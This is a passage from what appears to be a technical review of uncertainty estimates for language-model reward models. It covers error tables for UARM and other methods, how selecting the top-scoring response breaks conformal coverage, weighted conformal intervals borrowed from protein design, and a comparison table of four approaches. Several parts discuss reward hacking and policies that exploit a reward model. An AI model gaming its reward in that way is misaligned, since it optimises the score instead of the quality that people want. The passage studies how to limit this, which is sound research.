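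| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Evidential regression | 0.557 | 0.403 | 0.098 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error of the methods tested on all three datasets, including the other interval methods. However, this error depends on both how accurately a method predicts ratings and how well it ranks its predictions by uncertainty. The measure also favors methods that detect label noise over those that use ensemble disagreement, because even a perfect prediction differs from a noisy rating. The table doesn't report coverage, and the test responses came from the same datasets as the training data.

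The conversion from interval width to noise variance also seems to overestimate the variance. Pan and colleagues divide the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but for a normal distribution that interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The resulting variance is four times too high, so their policy update would reduce the influence of uncertain responses more than the theory implies. The abstract states that UARM reduces reward hacking, but offline tests alone can't show this. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift in the policy's responses could make the intervals unreliable.

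### How selection breaks the coverage guarantee

Even mild selection violates exchangeability. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. A range of 1.645 on either side of the score then covers the true quality of 90% of random responses. The highest-scoring response in a sample tends to have a positive error, so the range covers the winner less often:

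| Samples | Coverage of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 16 | About 70% |
| 100 | About 44% |
| 1,000 | About 19% |

The reward model in this example has no blind spots, and its errors are the same size for every response, so the guarantee fails only because of selection.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) showed how to restore the coverage guarantee in protein design, where researchers use a model's predictions to choose which new proteins to make. The method weights each labelled example by its probability under the distribution of the chosen designs divided by its probability under the distribution of the training data, so examples that resemble the designs count for more. The guarantee holds even though researchers chose the designs using a model trained on those same labelled examples.

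The full method requires retraining the model with each labelled example left out, which is impractical for a large reward model. A version that takes less compute uses labels held out from training. It suits language models quite well, because a developer can compute the probability of any response under both the trained policy and the reference policy. The developer would have to sample the held-out responses from the reference policy and have people rate them.

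The weighted method can need an impractical number of labels. For a target of 90% coverage, it returns an infinite interval when the new response's weight exceeds 10% of the total. Weights average 1 over the reference policy's responses, so 1,000 held-out responses have a total weight of about 1,000. A new response then gets an infinite interval if the optimized policy makes it more than 111 times as probable as the reference policy does. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable, and finite intervals would take roughly 200,000 labels. Each additional unit of KL divergence multiplies the number of labels by 2.7.

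Fannjiang and colleagues found the same trade-off. They sampled proteins with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted quality), so λ corresponds to 1/β in a KL penalty. In tests on fluorescent proteins, coverage stayed close to the 90% target, but the intervals widened as λ rose. With few training examples and a large λ, many intervals included every brightness in the dataset.

Another experiment involved the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with 10,000 labelled examples for calibration. Almost no intervals were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7. The researchers suggest using the growth in infinite intervals to decide how hard to optimize. On one of the fluorescence datasets, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 the designs' intervals became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of a natural parent protein.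 A developer could choose β in a similar way, by stopping when the intervals become too wide to show an improvement.

### The four approaches side by side

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Main failure | Evidence under optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | Label noise, and misfit on familiar data | One extra output | Arbitrary values on unfamiliar responses, and collapse when the mean overfits | URM's penalty improved PPO win rates. In simulated robot control, the variance still tracked errors on policies that exploited the model. |
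| Ensemble | Model uncertainty, as disagreement | Several reward models, heads or adapters | Errors that all members share | Higher gold scores in best-of-n and PPO, but some obvious exploits remained. |
| Bayesian head | Model uncertainty, as lack of coverage in the features | One matrix calculation after training | Defects that leave the features unchanged | Yang and colleagues reduced overoptimization in best-of-n. Xu and colleagues found small gains in short training runs with a judge. |
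| Calibrated interval | A range that covers a chosen share of ratings | Held-out ratings, and far more of them under strong optimization | Lost coverage once selection changes the responses | No policy training with UARM. Fannjiang and colleagues kept coverage in protein design, at the price of wider intervals. |
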